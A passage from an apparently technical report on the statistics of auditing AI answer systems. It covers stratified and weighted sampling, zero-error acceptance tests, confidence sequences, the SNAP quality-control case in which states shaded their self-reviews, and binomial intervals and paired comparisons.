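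Suppose a system's error rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points. An audit of 1,000 answers done on one day then has a margin of error of 4.3 points for the month, instead of 1.7. Spreading the questions evenly over every day of the month removes the extra error. There is some evidence of such variation. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) repeatedly gave one model the same physics task. The model's average score varied noticeably between days of the week, although weekly averages stayed close to the overall mean. One model and one task are limited evidence, but spreading the questions out takes so little extra effort that an auditor may as well do it.

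The searcher's location may matter less, at least within one country. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) submitted 528 searches about pregnancy and baby care as if from five US cities. Overviews appeared for 91% to 93% of searches in every city, and a comparison of 100 searches found no significant difference in content. But these questions mostly have the same answer everywhere, unlike questions about tax, voting or the nearest open pharmacy.

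Sampling across languages is harder because each language needs its own questions and graders. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of the sources that chatbots cite on mental health, used only three questions in each language other than English and lists this as a limitation. An error rate based on three questions would be nearly useless, because even if all three answers were right, the true error rate could be as high as 63%.

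The same audit used only free accounts without logging in, to avoid personalised answers. This makes an audit easier to repeat, but it excludes paying customers. If paying customers ask 30% of the questions and get 4% wrong answers, while everyone else gets 10%, the overall rate is 8.2% but a free-only audit will report 10%. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice, treated the logged-out chat products and their APIs as separate conditions and reported on each. Separate reporting is a good approach when the auditor doesn't know how many people use each one.

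Auditors can choose a language, city, day and type of account at random for each question, in proportion to how people use the product. This way they don't need to test every combination, of which four languages, five cities, seven days and two types of account already make 280. However, usually only the company knows the usage proportions.

### Weighted sampling for rare faults

A random sample large enough to measure a rare fault may be too expensive to grade. Unequal-probability sampling can reduce the cost by sampling more heavily from the items most likely to have the fault, then weighting the results to correct for the imbalance.

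Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which had been running for over a year:

1. Safety models give each post a risk score.
2. The system samples posts with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by their risk score. A small constant added to the score ensures that every post has some chance of selection.
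3. An AI model checks the sampled posts, typically 10,000 to 100,000 a day for each policy, against the written rules. People re-check a random part of them.
4. The system weights each post by its views divided by its selection probability. A high risk score therefore makes a post more likely to be in the sample but doesn't make it count for more in the estimate.

Across three policies, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking posts as samples based on views alone. In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Making the score less accurate widened the interval by up to 63% but did not bias the estimate.

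Relying too heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise. If the sampling probability depends on the fourth power of the score, the interval is almost three times as wide as when it depends on the score itself. A rule-breaking post with a low score is then very unlikely to be sampled, but if it is, its very large weight can dominate the estimate.

An auditor of an answer system could use an automated grader's estimate of how likely each answer is to be faulty as the risk score. If a fault occurs in 0.1% of answers, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten cases, while a sample of the same size drawn so that the fault is ten times as common would contain about 100. The auditor would have to collect and score many more answers than people grade, which is easy for a company and possible for an outsider whose access isn't limited. Pinterest keeps its rates confidential, so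 outsiders can check its method but not its results.

### Adapting the allocation during the audit

Neyman's rule depends on standard deviations that the auditor doesn't know before grading. A small pilot can estimate them, but the estimates can be badly misleading. If the auditor grades 20 answers about simple facts and the true error rate is 3%, there is a 54% chance of finding no errors. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula assigns no further answers to simple facts, which make up 60% of the questions. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less precise than sampling equal numbers from each group.

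One remedy is to update the allocation as the grades come in. *TS-Neyman* (2026) repeatedly draws plausible values for each group's standard deviation, given the results so far, and uses them to choose which group to sample next. Groups with few results have uncertain standard deviations, so the method keeps sampling from them. Its allocation approaches Neyman's as the sample grows, but that guarantee is less useful for a small audit.

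An auditor can also use a smaller model to estimate how hard each question is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed, and sampled more heavily from the groups with more disagreement. On four benchmarks, this method needed 22.9% fewer graded answers on average than a simple random sample of the same precision.

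Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to every group's estimated standard deviation to guard against a misleading zero. Since the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong score can't exceed 0.5, one group's sampling rate can be at most about 1.7 times another's, apart from rounding. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the grouping rather than from Neyman's rule.

For the three-group example, adaptive allocation could improve on sampling equal numbers from each group by less than 0.1 points, which hardly justifies the extra work. It is more promising when errors are rare and concentrated in a few groups. The best allocation also depends on the purpose of the audit. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) finds that Neyman allocation can neglect the prompts that matter most when the aim is to decide whether to accept an update rather than to estimate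 its error rate.

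## Testing a claimed error rate and re-checking a company's own grading

If a company says its assistant gets fewer than 5% of answers wrong, an outsider can test the claim by checking as few as 59 answers, though estimating the error rate precisely takes many more. Financial auditors run similar tests when they check whether a business follows its own rules, such as having a manager approve every payment. They mainly want to know whether staff skip the approval too often for auditors to rely on it.

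### Passing or failing a limit

Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, the auditor considers three numbers before choosing a sample size. The tolerable rate is the highest rate of broken rules the auditor would accept. The expected rate is the auditor's best guess at the true rate, perhaps from a small pilot. The third number is the risk, often 5% or 10%, that the auditor will take of accepting a true rate above the tolerable rate. A lower tolerable rate, a higher expected rate or a smaller risk calls for a larger sample, according to XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530*, New Zealand's version of the international sampling standard.

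The tolerable error rate depends on the other safeguards. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less when the auditor has no other evidence that a rule works, and 10% or more when the auditor has some. By the same reasoning, a pharmacy might tolerate wrong answers 10% of the time from an assistant if a pharmacist checks every answer, but far less often if nobody does.

The British version of the standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), treats wrongly accepting a claim as the main danger, because it can lead to a wrong audit opinion. Wrongly rejecting a claim usually just means more work. An AI company might consider wrongful rejection more serious than that, because it could lose customers after failing a public test, even if later work cleared it.

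The simplest test passes a system only if the sample contains no errors. If exactly 5% of answers are wrong, each randomly drawn answer has a 95% chance of being right, and the chance that *n* in a row are right is 0.95ⁿ. For a limit *L* and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting, the auditor needs:

(1 − *L*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *L*)

For a 5% limit this gives 58.4, so 59 answers without an error are enough. A 1% limit requires 299. The required number is approximately 3 / *L*. The PCAOB's example is nearly identical, with 60 items, no deviations and a 5% limit.

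A test that allows one error needs a larger sample than a test that allows none, because a bad system can pass with either zero errors or one. If a system's true error rate equals the limit *L*, the chance of at most one error in *n* answers is (1 − *L*)ⁿ + *nL*(1 − *L*)ⁿ⁻¹. For a 5% limit, this chance first falls below 5% at 93 answers.

All the tests in this table have a 5% limit on the error rate and at most a 5% chance of passing a system at or above that limit. The small test also often fails systems well below the limit. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance of 59 right answers in a row is 0.98⁵⁹, or 30%, so the system fails 70% of the time.

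| Errors allowed | Answers needed | Chance that a 1% system fails | Chance that a 2% system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45% | 70% |
| 1 | 93 | 24% | 56% |
| 2 | 124 | 13% | 45% |
| 9 | 311 | under 1% | 10% |

A system with a 3% error rate would fail even the largest of these tests nearly half the time, so a company that expects its error rate to be close to the limit should want a big sample.

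Failing a test doesn't show that the error rate is above the limit. A system with one error in 59 answers fails the first test, but the best estimate of its error rate is only 1.7%. In the PCAOB's example, two or more deviations in 60 are too risky to accept, and the auditor decides whether to accept exactly one. Accepting one carries a lot of risk, because a system at the 5% limit would produce one error or none in 60 answers 19% of the time.

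These calculations assume perfect grading, and small tests are very sensitive to grading mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of right answers, a system that never makes a mistake will fail the 59-answer test 95% of the time. People should therefore check every flag before it counts. Missed errors make the test easier to pass. If the grader detects only 80% of errors, a 5% error rate will appear to be 4%, and the chance of wrongly accepting the system rises from 5% to 9%. The auditor can bring that risk back to 5% by requiring 74 answers without a detected error.

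Under the auditing standards, a selected item that the auditor can't examine, perhaps because someone lost the document, ordinarily counts as a deviation. The auditor replaces an item that the test doesn't apply to, such as a properly cancelled cheque. In an audit of an answer system, the auditor could replace a log entry that turns out to be the company's own test, but would count an answer that the company failed to save as wrong. A single unsaved answer would fail the 59-answer test, so the company would have a good reason to keep its records.

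Companies often describe an embarrassing answer as a one-off. The FRC allows auditors to treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare" circumstances, and only after they have done extra work to be highly certain that it doesn't affect the rest of the population. If several errors share a feature, the auditor may examine every item with that feature. For example, if a company blames a wrong answer on a satirical web page, an auditor could ask it to show how many other answers used satirical pages.

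### Monetary-unit sampling and its equivalent for harm

A payment with a missing signature may still be correct. To estimate how much money is misstated, auditors often use monetary-unit sampling. They draw individual pounds at random from the total and examine the invoice each pound belongs to, so larger invoices are more likely to be selected.

Suppose an account contains £1 million of invoices, and the auditor takes every 10,000th pound from a random start, which makes 100 selections. A £5,000 invoice has a 50% chance of selection and a £100 invoice a 1% chance. If the £5,000 invoice is selected and turns out to be overstated by £1,000, the auditor divides the £1,000 by the 50% chance of selection and projects a £2,000 overstatement. Under the zero-error test, if 59 randomly drawn pounds all belong to correct invoices, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 5% of the money is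 misstated.

An auditor of an answer system could replace pounds with exposure, the number of people who see an answer. For a search summary that shows the same text to many people, the auditor would sample views and estimate the share that show a wrong answer.

Harm is harder to measure because nobody records it in a ledger. The auditor would have to give each question a stake, a rough estimate of how much damage a wrong answer could do. Suppose 90% of questions are everyday ones with a stake of 1, 9% are about money with a stake of 10, and 1% are medical with a stake of 100. Medical questions make up 36% of the total stake, so a stake-weighted sample of 1,000 would include about 357 of them instead of ten. If 20% of medical answers and 5% of the others are wrong, as in the earlier example of drug doses, the stake-weighted error rate is 10.4%. Fixing every medical error would lower it to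 3.2%, but would barely change the unweighted error rate.

The weighted rate is only as reliable as the stakes used to calculate it. Cutting the medical stake from 100 to 50 would lower the rate from 10.4% to 8.3% without changing any answers, so the auditor should publish the stakes before collecting answers. The method also inherits a weakness from accounting, where an invoice recorded at far less than its true value is unlikely to be selected. Likewise, a question about mixing two cleaning products might be filed under housekeeping, given a stake of 1, and almost never checked.

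Occasionally a payment formula determines how much each error counts. Companies buy biodiversity credits to fund conservation, and the payments can depend on a diversity score calculated from wildlife records. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, point out that labelling cattle as a lion could inflate such a score far more than confusing two common species. In their Kenyan data, diversity fell from 8.16 to 4.94 when experts corrected the submitted labels. Their method, ATLAS, has experts check the groups of records where corrections are most likely to change the score. Across five similarly complicated scores, it needed 36% to 71% fewer expert checks than random selection.

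### Why repeated looks break an interval

If an auditor finds one error in 59 answers, then grades 34 more and applies the 93-answer test, a bad system gets two chances to pass. A system with a 5% error rate passes one test or the other 7.5% of the time, or 9.3% of the time if the auditor is also willing to go on to 124 answers. The international standard nonetheless lists extending the sample as an option when the results are inconclusive.

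Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem. The 95% applies only to an interval calculated once, from a sample whose size doesn't depend on the results. If an auditor calculates an interval at ten evenly spaced points during an audit, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of them misses the true rate. An auditor who stops at the first interesting result is likely to stop at an interval that misses. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test is certain to get a false positive eventually.

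*Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes a confidence sequence as a series of intervals that lets an analyst keep calculating and use the data to decide when to stop. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true rate, so the auditor can stop at any of them.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple way to build one, which is to spread the 5% risk over all the possible looks. The look after *n* answers gets a share δₙ of the total risk δ:

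δₙ = 6δ / (π²*n*²)

half-width = √( ln(2/δₙ) / (2*n*) )

The shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The resulting interval is very wide, extending 9.5 points each way after 1,000 answers, compared with 1.8 points for the textbook interval around a 9% error rate. Repeated looking explains only part of the difference, since the same method with a single look still gives 4.3 points. The interval is also wide because the formula doesn't account for rare errors varying less. With this formula, showing that an error rate is below 5% would take almost 4,200 answers without a single error.

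Betting gives a much better test. Suppose an auditor starts with £1 and bets repeatedly that the error rate is below 5%. Each right answer multiplies the money by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and each wrong answer by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. If 5% of answers are wrong, the bet is fair, because 0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1. The chance that a fair bet ever turns £1 into £20 is at most one in 20. An auditor who reaches £20 can therefore stop and accept the system, with no more than a 5% risk of wrongly accepting it, however often they checked the results along the way.

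It takes 97 right answers in a row to reach £20, compared with 59 to pass the fixed test. But a wrong answer no longer ends the test, and the system can make up for it with about 29 more right answers. A system with a 2% error rate passes after about 250 answers on average, and it always passes if the auditor can keep going. The 0.98 and 0.02 in the bet are chosen for a system with that error rate. A system with a 4% error rate is also within the limit, but would pass only about a quarter of the time.

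Zhou and colleagues use bets like these, including versions that adjust to the results so far, to search for a failure mode. A failure mode is a group of at least a given share of cases (5% in the experiments) on which the system's accuracy is below a threshold. After each result, the auditor can choose which group to sample next. One bet is against the claim that no such group exists. A second bet, which can begin only after a set number of cases, is against the claim that the auditor's strategy will find one.

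This was tested on an AI system that extracts social facts, such as whether a patient has stable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the kind of fact. With the threshold at 83%, the software auditor learned to focus on the weak categories without being told which they were. In simulations with science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak spot could prove it with 15 to 25 answers.

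Passing such an audit may be weak evidence that a system is sound. In the same simulations, less adaptive auditors often passed systems in which the researchers had planted a fault. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming that a system is sound after a weak search. Their method also can't estimate the overall error rate, because the auditor deliberately looks for hard cases.

The number of expert checks needed to estimate an error rate under continuous monitoring varies a lot. Lin and colleagues counted the checks needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 points at 95.5% confidence. On 33,403 Kenyan wildlife records, ATLAS needed a median of 603, an earlier confidence sequence needed 4,021, and the textbook interval, with its sample size fixed in advance, needed 1,481. ATLAS needed fewer checks than the textbook interval, even though it lets auditors look at the results at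 any time, because it also predicts the corrections and samples more from uncertain groups. On two of the other three datasets, the textbook interval needed only about half as many checks as ATLAS, although it had the unrealistic advantage of knowing the true variance.

An auditor can also monitor an automated grader and its human re-checks together. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds one confidence sequence for the average automated score and another for the average gap between human and automated scores, then adds them. The auditor can decide after each answer whether to request a human check. But the interval must allow for weights of up to 1 divided by the smallest chance of a human check, so it will be very wide if some answers have only a 1% chance of being checked. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses older models' results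 to predict which benchmark questions a new model will get right. Its intervals stay valid even if the predictions are poor.

Companies can use similar methods to decide which answers a person should review before they go out. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends every decision with a low confidence score to a human and spot-checks the rest at random. Each error found by a spot check is given extra weight to account for errors in the decisions nobody checked. If too many errors go uncaught, the software raises the score needed to avoid review. In tests on screening harmful chatbot responses, the share of errors that went uncaught was close to the chosen target, though slightly above it for two of the three methods on one dataset.

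The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. One part of its margin is 1 divided by the product of the spot-check rate and the number of errors. With 5% spot checks and 100 errors, that part alone is 20 percentage points. The method also assumes that the human reviewer is always right.

### Re-grading what the states have graded

All these tests assume that the auditor does the grading. A company could grade far more of its own answers than any outsider could, and the US food-benefit programme, SNAP, shows how an outsider might use such grades. States decide who qualifies and how much each household receives, and each state then reviews a random sample of its own decisions. The federal Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) reviews part of that sample again.

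The SNAP payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits, so it is a share of money, not of households. Small errors don't count, and the threshold for 2026 is $58. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) reports that in 2023 reviewers checked 45,467 cases from a caseload of 22.2 million households, and federal staff re-reviewed about a third of those cases.

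The federal regulation *Determination of State agency program performance* (eCFR) uses the regression estimator described earlier to combine the two reviews. The state corresponds to the automated grader, and federal staff correspond to the people who re-check its grades.

Suppose a state finds an average overpayment of $12 across its whole sample and $11 on the re-reviewed cases, where federal staff find $15. The formula adds a fraction, *b*, of the state's $1 difference to the federal average. If *b* is 0.9, the corrected average is $15 + 0.9 × $1, or $15.90. With an average benefit of $200, that is an overpayment rate of about 8%. FNS does the same for underpayments and adds the two rates, so that overpayments and underpayments don't cancel out.

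The regulation also covers states that don't finish their reviews. If a state completes less than 98% of its required sample, FNS raises each of its two rates by twice the missing share times the standard error. If a state skipped 10% of its cases, a rate with a standard error of 1.1 points would rise by only 0.22 points. If FNS instead counted the missing cases as entirely wrong, much as a financial auditor would, a 10% rate would rise by about nine points. The penalty is so light that a state could gain by dropping its worst cases. If FNS can't correct serious problems with a state's sampling or data, it can go further and assign an error rate based on the best information available, which the state can appeal.

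### How the states shaded their reviews

The Agriculture Department's inspector general (USDA OIG) audited this system in eight states and published the results in September 2015 as *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate*. In all eight states, consultants or review committees had worked to reduce or remove errors that the states' own reviewers had found.

Reviewers usually investigated a case further only after finding an error in it. They might ask for extra pay slips in the hope that a longer average would bring the household's income closer to the figure on file. They might also ask about childcare or prescription costs that the household had never reported. In one case this cut an error from $164 to $84, and in another from $91 to $74. Cases that looked correct got no such attention, so the extra work could only lower the error rate. An auditor of AI answers who re-checks only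 the flagged ones introduces the same bias.

In one state, reviewers' efforts of this kind lowered the reported rate from 3.86% to 3.45%. A committee lowered what was apparently the same state's rate from 3.45% to 2.91%. Seven of the states had hired a consultant, and their average reported rate fell from 7.6% the year before to 3.3% the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. Four of the seven soon received accuracy bonuses totaling over $15 million.

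FNS objected that the audit hadn't ruled out other causes. The objection is fair about the size of the drop, since a state is most likely to hire a consultant after an unusually bad year, and its error rate would probably have fallen the next year anyway. But luck could hardly produce an average fall of more than four points in seven states, and the inspector found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained it. The strongest evidence comes from the consultants' own documents, including a report that recommended praising reviewers "for each review finding that confirms a correct case."

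FNS also complained that the inspector had examined only 80 of 8,936 cases in one group and 60 of 3,167 in another. Because the inspector drew the cases at random, the share examined hardly matters. The small number of cases limited how precisely the audit could measure the problem, but the audit could still show that it existed.

Federal re-reviews were supposed to catch the errors that state reviewers hid, and the regression formula removes a state's bias only if they do. If a state adds a prescription cost to the file that hides an error, and the federal reviewer accepts it, the two reviews agree and the correction is zero. The inspector judged the federal reviews inadequate.

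The inspector traced the problem to a conflict of interest. States graded themselves, and they received bonuses for low error rates and penalties for high ones. A National Academy panel had made the same criticism in 1987 and proposed that the federal government do all the reviews. The inspector recommended that FNS consider doing this, or contracting with an unaffiliated reviewer, if the benefits justified the cost.

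### Penalties that depend on a point estimate

From October 2027, states will have to pay a share of SNAP benefits based on their measured error rate. States below 6% will pay nothing, those from 6% to just under 8% will pay 5% of benefits, those from 8% to just under 10% will pay 10%, and those at 10% or above will pay 15%. States at 13.33% or above are exempt for the first two years.

Bauer and Schanzenbach argue that chance will largely decide who pays. The average standard error is about 1.1 points, so a typical 95% interval is 4.4 points wide, while the middle bands are only two points wide. Even a state with a true rate of 7%, in the middle of a band, has a 36% chance of landing in the wrong one. Reducing that chance to 5% would take nearly five times as many reviews. On 2023 figures, California had a 52% chance of paying nothing and a 48% chance of paying the full 15%, a difference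 of more than $2 billion. Its measured rate was close to 13.33%, and a slightly higher rate would have exempted it from paying.

Older penalties, which remain in force, allow for sampling error. A state is liable only if there is a 95% statistical probability, for at least the second year running, that its rate is above 105% of the national figure. This protects states from bad luck, but also those with imprecise measurements. If the national rate is 10%, the threshold is 10.5%. According to Bauer and Schanzenbach, the lower end of the state's interval must exceed this threshold, so a state with a standard error of 1.1 points avoids the penalty unless its measured rate is above about 12.7%. Alaska, with a standard error of 3.9 points, would avoid it with a measured rate of up to about 18%.

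A regulator of AI companies would face the same choice. If the regulator has to prove that a company is over the limit, the company benefits from a small sample and has little reason to help enlarge it. If the company has to prove that it is under the limit, as in the 59-answer test, a small sample counts against it. The second arrangement is usually better for an outsider who depends on the company for data, because it gives the company a reason to want a precise answer. A penalty based on the point estimate alone favours neither side on average, but it should at least rise smoothly with the error rate instead of jumping at fixed points.

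### What AI companies would have to provide

A similar scheme for answer systems would need more than a company's error rate and a promise that it graded carefully. At a minimum:

1. The outside body draws the sample from the company's complete log, or checks that the company drew it at random.
2. The company saves each answer with the user's question, the earlier conversation, the system version and any web pages the answer relied on.
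3. Every company uses the same written grading standard, and gives right answers as much scrutiny as apparent errors.
4. The company submits all its grades before anyone chooses which answers to re-check.
5. The outside body re-checks a random part of the sample, including answers that the company passed, without seeing the company's grades.
6. If the company withholds answers or breaks the rules, the outside body can count those answers as wrong or assign an error rate.

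The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and a company grades 3,000 of them knowing which 1,000 the outsiders will re-check. It grades those 1,000 honestly and finds 10% wrong, but reports only 4% wrong among the other 2,000, for an overall rate of 6%. The company's and the outsiders' grades agree on every re-checked answer, so *b* is 1 and the formula gives 10% + (6% − 10%) = 6%. The re-check would appear to show that the company's grading was flawless, even though the published error rate was four percentage points too low.

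The company's grades may not be worth using. Suppose the true error rate is 9%, the company grades 3,000 answers honestly and well (with a squared correlation of 0.7 between its grades and the outsiders'), and the outsiders re-check 1,000 of them. The margin of error is then about 1.3 percentage points. Outsiders working alone could match that by grading about 1,875 answers, or 875 more. At ten minutes an answer, the extra grading would take one person about a month, though difficult answers can take hours each.

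SNAP reviews cost far more because staff interview households again and examine their finances. Bauer and Schanzenbach put the cost at about $100 million a year, or roughly $2,200 a case. Doing without the states' reviews would therefore be expensive for the federal government. Most AI answers are much cheaper to check, so the 1987 panel's proposal that outsiders do all the grading suits answer systems better than food benefits. The outsiders would still need the company to give them a random sample from its log, since they can't produce one themselves.

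## Reporting uncertainty

An auditor who grades 50 answers and finds two wrong has measured an error rate of 4%. The textbook interval, 1.96 standard errors each way, runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, although an error rate can't be negative. If all 50 answers had been right, the interval would have run from 0% to 0%, although 50 right answers don't prove that the system never makes mistakes.

### Three intervals for a small sample

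The textbook interval goes wrong because it calculates the standard error from the sample's own error rate. A sample that happens to contain few errors therefore gives both a low estimate and a narrow interval around it. The Wilson interval, from 1927, considers each possible true rate *p* and uses the standard error that *p* would produce. It keeps every *p* within 1.96 of those standard errors of the sample's rate, *p̂*. With *z* = 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

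( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

When an audit finds two errors in 50 answers, the textbook interval excludes a true error rate of 12%. But if the true rate were 12%, the standard error would be 4.6 points, and the observed rate of 4% would be only 1.7 standard errors away. The Wilson interval therefore includes 12%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. The 95% interval excludes a possible error rate only if that rate would give a less than 2.5% chance of seeing as few errors as the audit found, or a less than 2.5% chance of seeing as many. This guarantees that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, but the actual share is usually higher, so the intervals are wider than they need to be.

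| Method | 2 errors in 50 | 0 errors in 50 | Share of intervals containing a true rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | −1.4% to 9.4% | 0% to 0% | 87% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0% to 7.1% | 95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 7.1% | 99% |

The Wilson interval is the best default for a simple random sample. Clopper-Pearson suits an auditor who must guarantee at least 95% coverage, perhaps because a penalty depends on the result.

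The textbook interval can be unreliable even with a few hundred answers. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that it contains a true error rate of 0.5% in 94.5% of samples of 591 answers, but in only 79.2% of samples of 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one error, and the upper limit for these samples falls from just above 0.5% at 591 answers to just below it at 592.

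*Position* tested the intervals on simulated AI evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely both did well. The simulations spread the true accuracy evenly from 0% to 100%, so the textbook interval would probably do worse in an audit of a product that is usually right.

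Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, did badly too. Resampling cannot produce an error if the original sample contains none. Arawjo also found bootstrap intervals overconfident in nearly every case and advises against them for samples under 100.

None of these formulas accounts for related questions. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew 100 maths problems from ten templates, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score about half the time. Resampling whole templates raised this coverage to 85%, which is still too low because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates vary. Multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of a design effect estimated from other questions brought coverage close to 95%. An auditor with few distinct questions could borrow the design effect from an earlier audit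 of a similar product.

### These questions or questions like them

An interval also depends on whether the auditor reports what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions asked, or generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. Two systems can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a different set of questions might have reversed their ranking.

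The report behind NIST's summary, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, estimates generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model gives each system one number, *a*, and each question another, *d*, for its difficulty. If *P* is the chance of a wrong answer, then:

ln( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = *a* + *d*

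The model treats question difficulties as random draws, usually from a bell curve. Suppose a system has a 9% chance of getting a question of average difficulty wrong. The chance is 21% for a question one unit harder and 3.5% for one that is one unit easier. The generalized error rate is the average over all difficulties. If difficulty has a standard deviation of one unit, this rate is about 12%, because harder questions raise the average more than easier ones lower it. An auditor who reported the 9% for an average question would understate how often the system is wrong.

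Keller and colleagues applied such models to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. The accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, only some of which can be checked against the data.

The model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the tables task, they were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. An auditor would therefore gain more from new questions on the tables task, and relatively more from repeat runs on the fallacies task.

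Difficulty estimates can also point to faulty questions, since a question that every system gets wrong may have a wrong reference answer. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses the same kind of model to account for repeated runs of each prompt when comparing chatbots with web search on and off.

### What the interval leaves out

Suppose an auditor finds 90 wrong answers in 1,000. The Wilson interval runs from 7.4% to 10.9% and covers only the chance error from sampling. It leaves out at least five other sources of uncertainty:

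- The frame may miss some questions. If it misses a tenth of what users ask, and 30% of the answers to those questions are wrong, the true rate is 11.1%.
- Another reasonable grading standard could give a very different rate. The auditor can report the rate under a second standard, or publish a specification curve.
- Some reference answers may be wrong. If 3% are, the rate could be anywhere from 6% to 12%.
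- The auditor may have failed to collect some answers. If another 53 questions got no usable reply, the rate for all 1,053 could be anywhere from 8.5% to 13.6%.
- The company may have changed the product since. The interval applies only to the dates of the audit.

It is more honest to report these ranges separately from the sampling interval than to combine them all into one wider interval, because nobody knows how likely each value in these ranges is. A conclusion that holds even at the unfavourable end of each range is much stronger than one that holds only near the middle.

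Fiedler recommends stating which kinds of randomness an interval includes. Oumi says its results are "within an acceptable range with high confidence", based on a statistical model and its graders' error rates, but its post doesn't give the range.

### Including the grader's error

An auditor who corrects for an automated grader's mistakes has to estimate how often it makes them, and that estimate has its own chance error. Fiedler accounts for this error by resampling the automated grades and the human re-checks separately.

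Take the earlier audit in which an automated grader flagged 1,200 of 10,000 answers. People re-checked a random 500. They judged 44 of the 70 flagged answers wrong, and 10 of the 430 passed ones. The estimated error rate is:

0.12 × 44/70 + 0.88 × 10/430 = 9.6%

This is another way of writing the regression estimator with the best *b*. To get the interval, the auditor uses a computer to:

1. Draw 10,000 automated verdicts at random from the original 10,000, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Calculate the share flagged.
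2. Draw 500 re-checked answers from the original 500 in the same way, keeping each answer's human and automated verdicts together. Calculate the share of flagged answers and the share of passed answers that people judged wrong.
3. Put the three shares into the formula above and record the result.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, then drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results.

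The remaining results run from about 7.7% to 11.5%. An auditor who skipped the second step and treated the re-check results as exact would get an interval of only 9.2% to 10.0%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 human checks, so grading another 10,000 answers automatically would hardly narrow the interval.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for calculating an interval with the Rogan-Gladen correction. On these numbers the interval is wider, about 5% to 11%.

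Resampling needs a reasonable number of errors in the sample. If people had found no wrong answers among the 430 passed ones, every resample would also have contained none, and the interval would not have reflected missed errors at all. Yet up to 0.7% of passed answers could still have been wrong, enough to add 0.6 points to the error rate. The method also treats the human verdicts as correct, so the interval doesn't account for any mistakes people made.

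### Comparing two systems

Two systems often answer the same questions, and the analysis should use that fact. Suppose systems A and B each answer the same 500 questions:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 440 | 15 | 455 |
| A wrong | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 470 | 30 | 500 |

System A gets 9% of its answers wrong and system B gets 6%. Their Wilson intervals, 6.8% to 11.8% and 4.2% to 8.4%, overlap, and many readers would take that to mean there is no clear difference. Calculating an interval for the difference as if the two sets of answers were unrelated seems to confirm this, because the interval runs from −0.3 to 6.3 percentage points, which includes zero.

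Both systems were right or both were wrong on 455 of the questions, so those questions don't help determine which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 45. If the systems were equally accurate, each of these would be equally likely to go against A or B. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 in either direction. Here it is 3.6%, which is below the customary 5%, so the result counts as evidence that B is more accurate.

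The size of the difference matters more than the p-value. Let *b* now be the number of questions that only A got wrong, and *c* the number that only B got wrong:

difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

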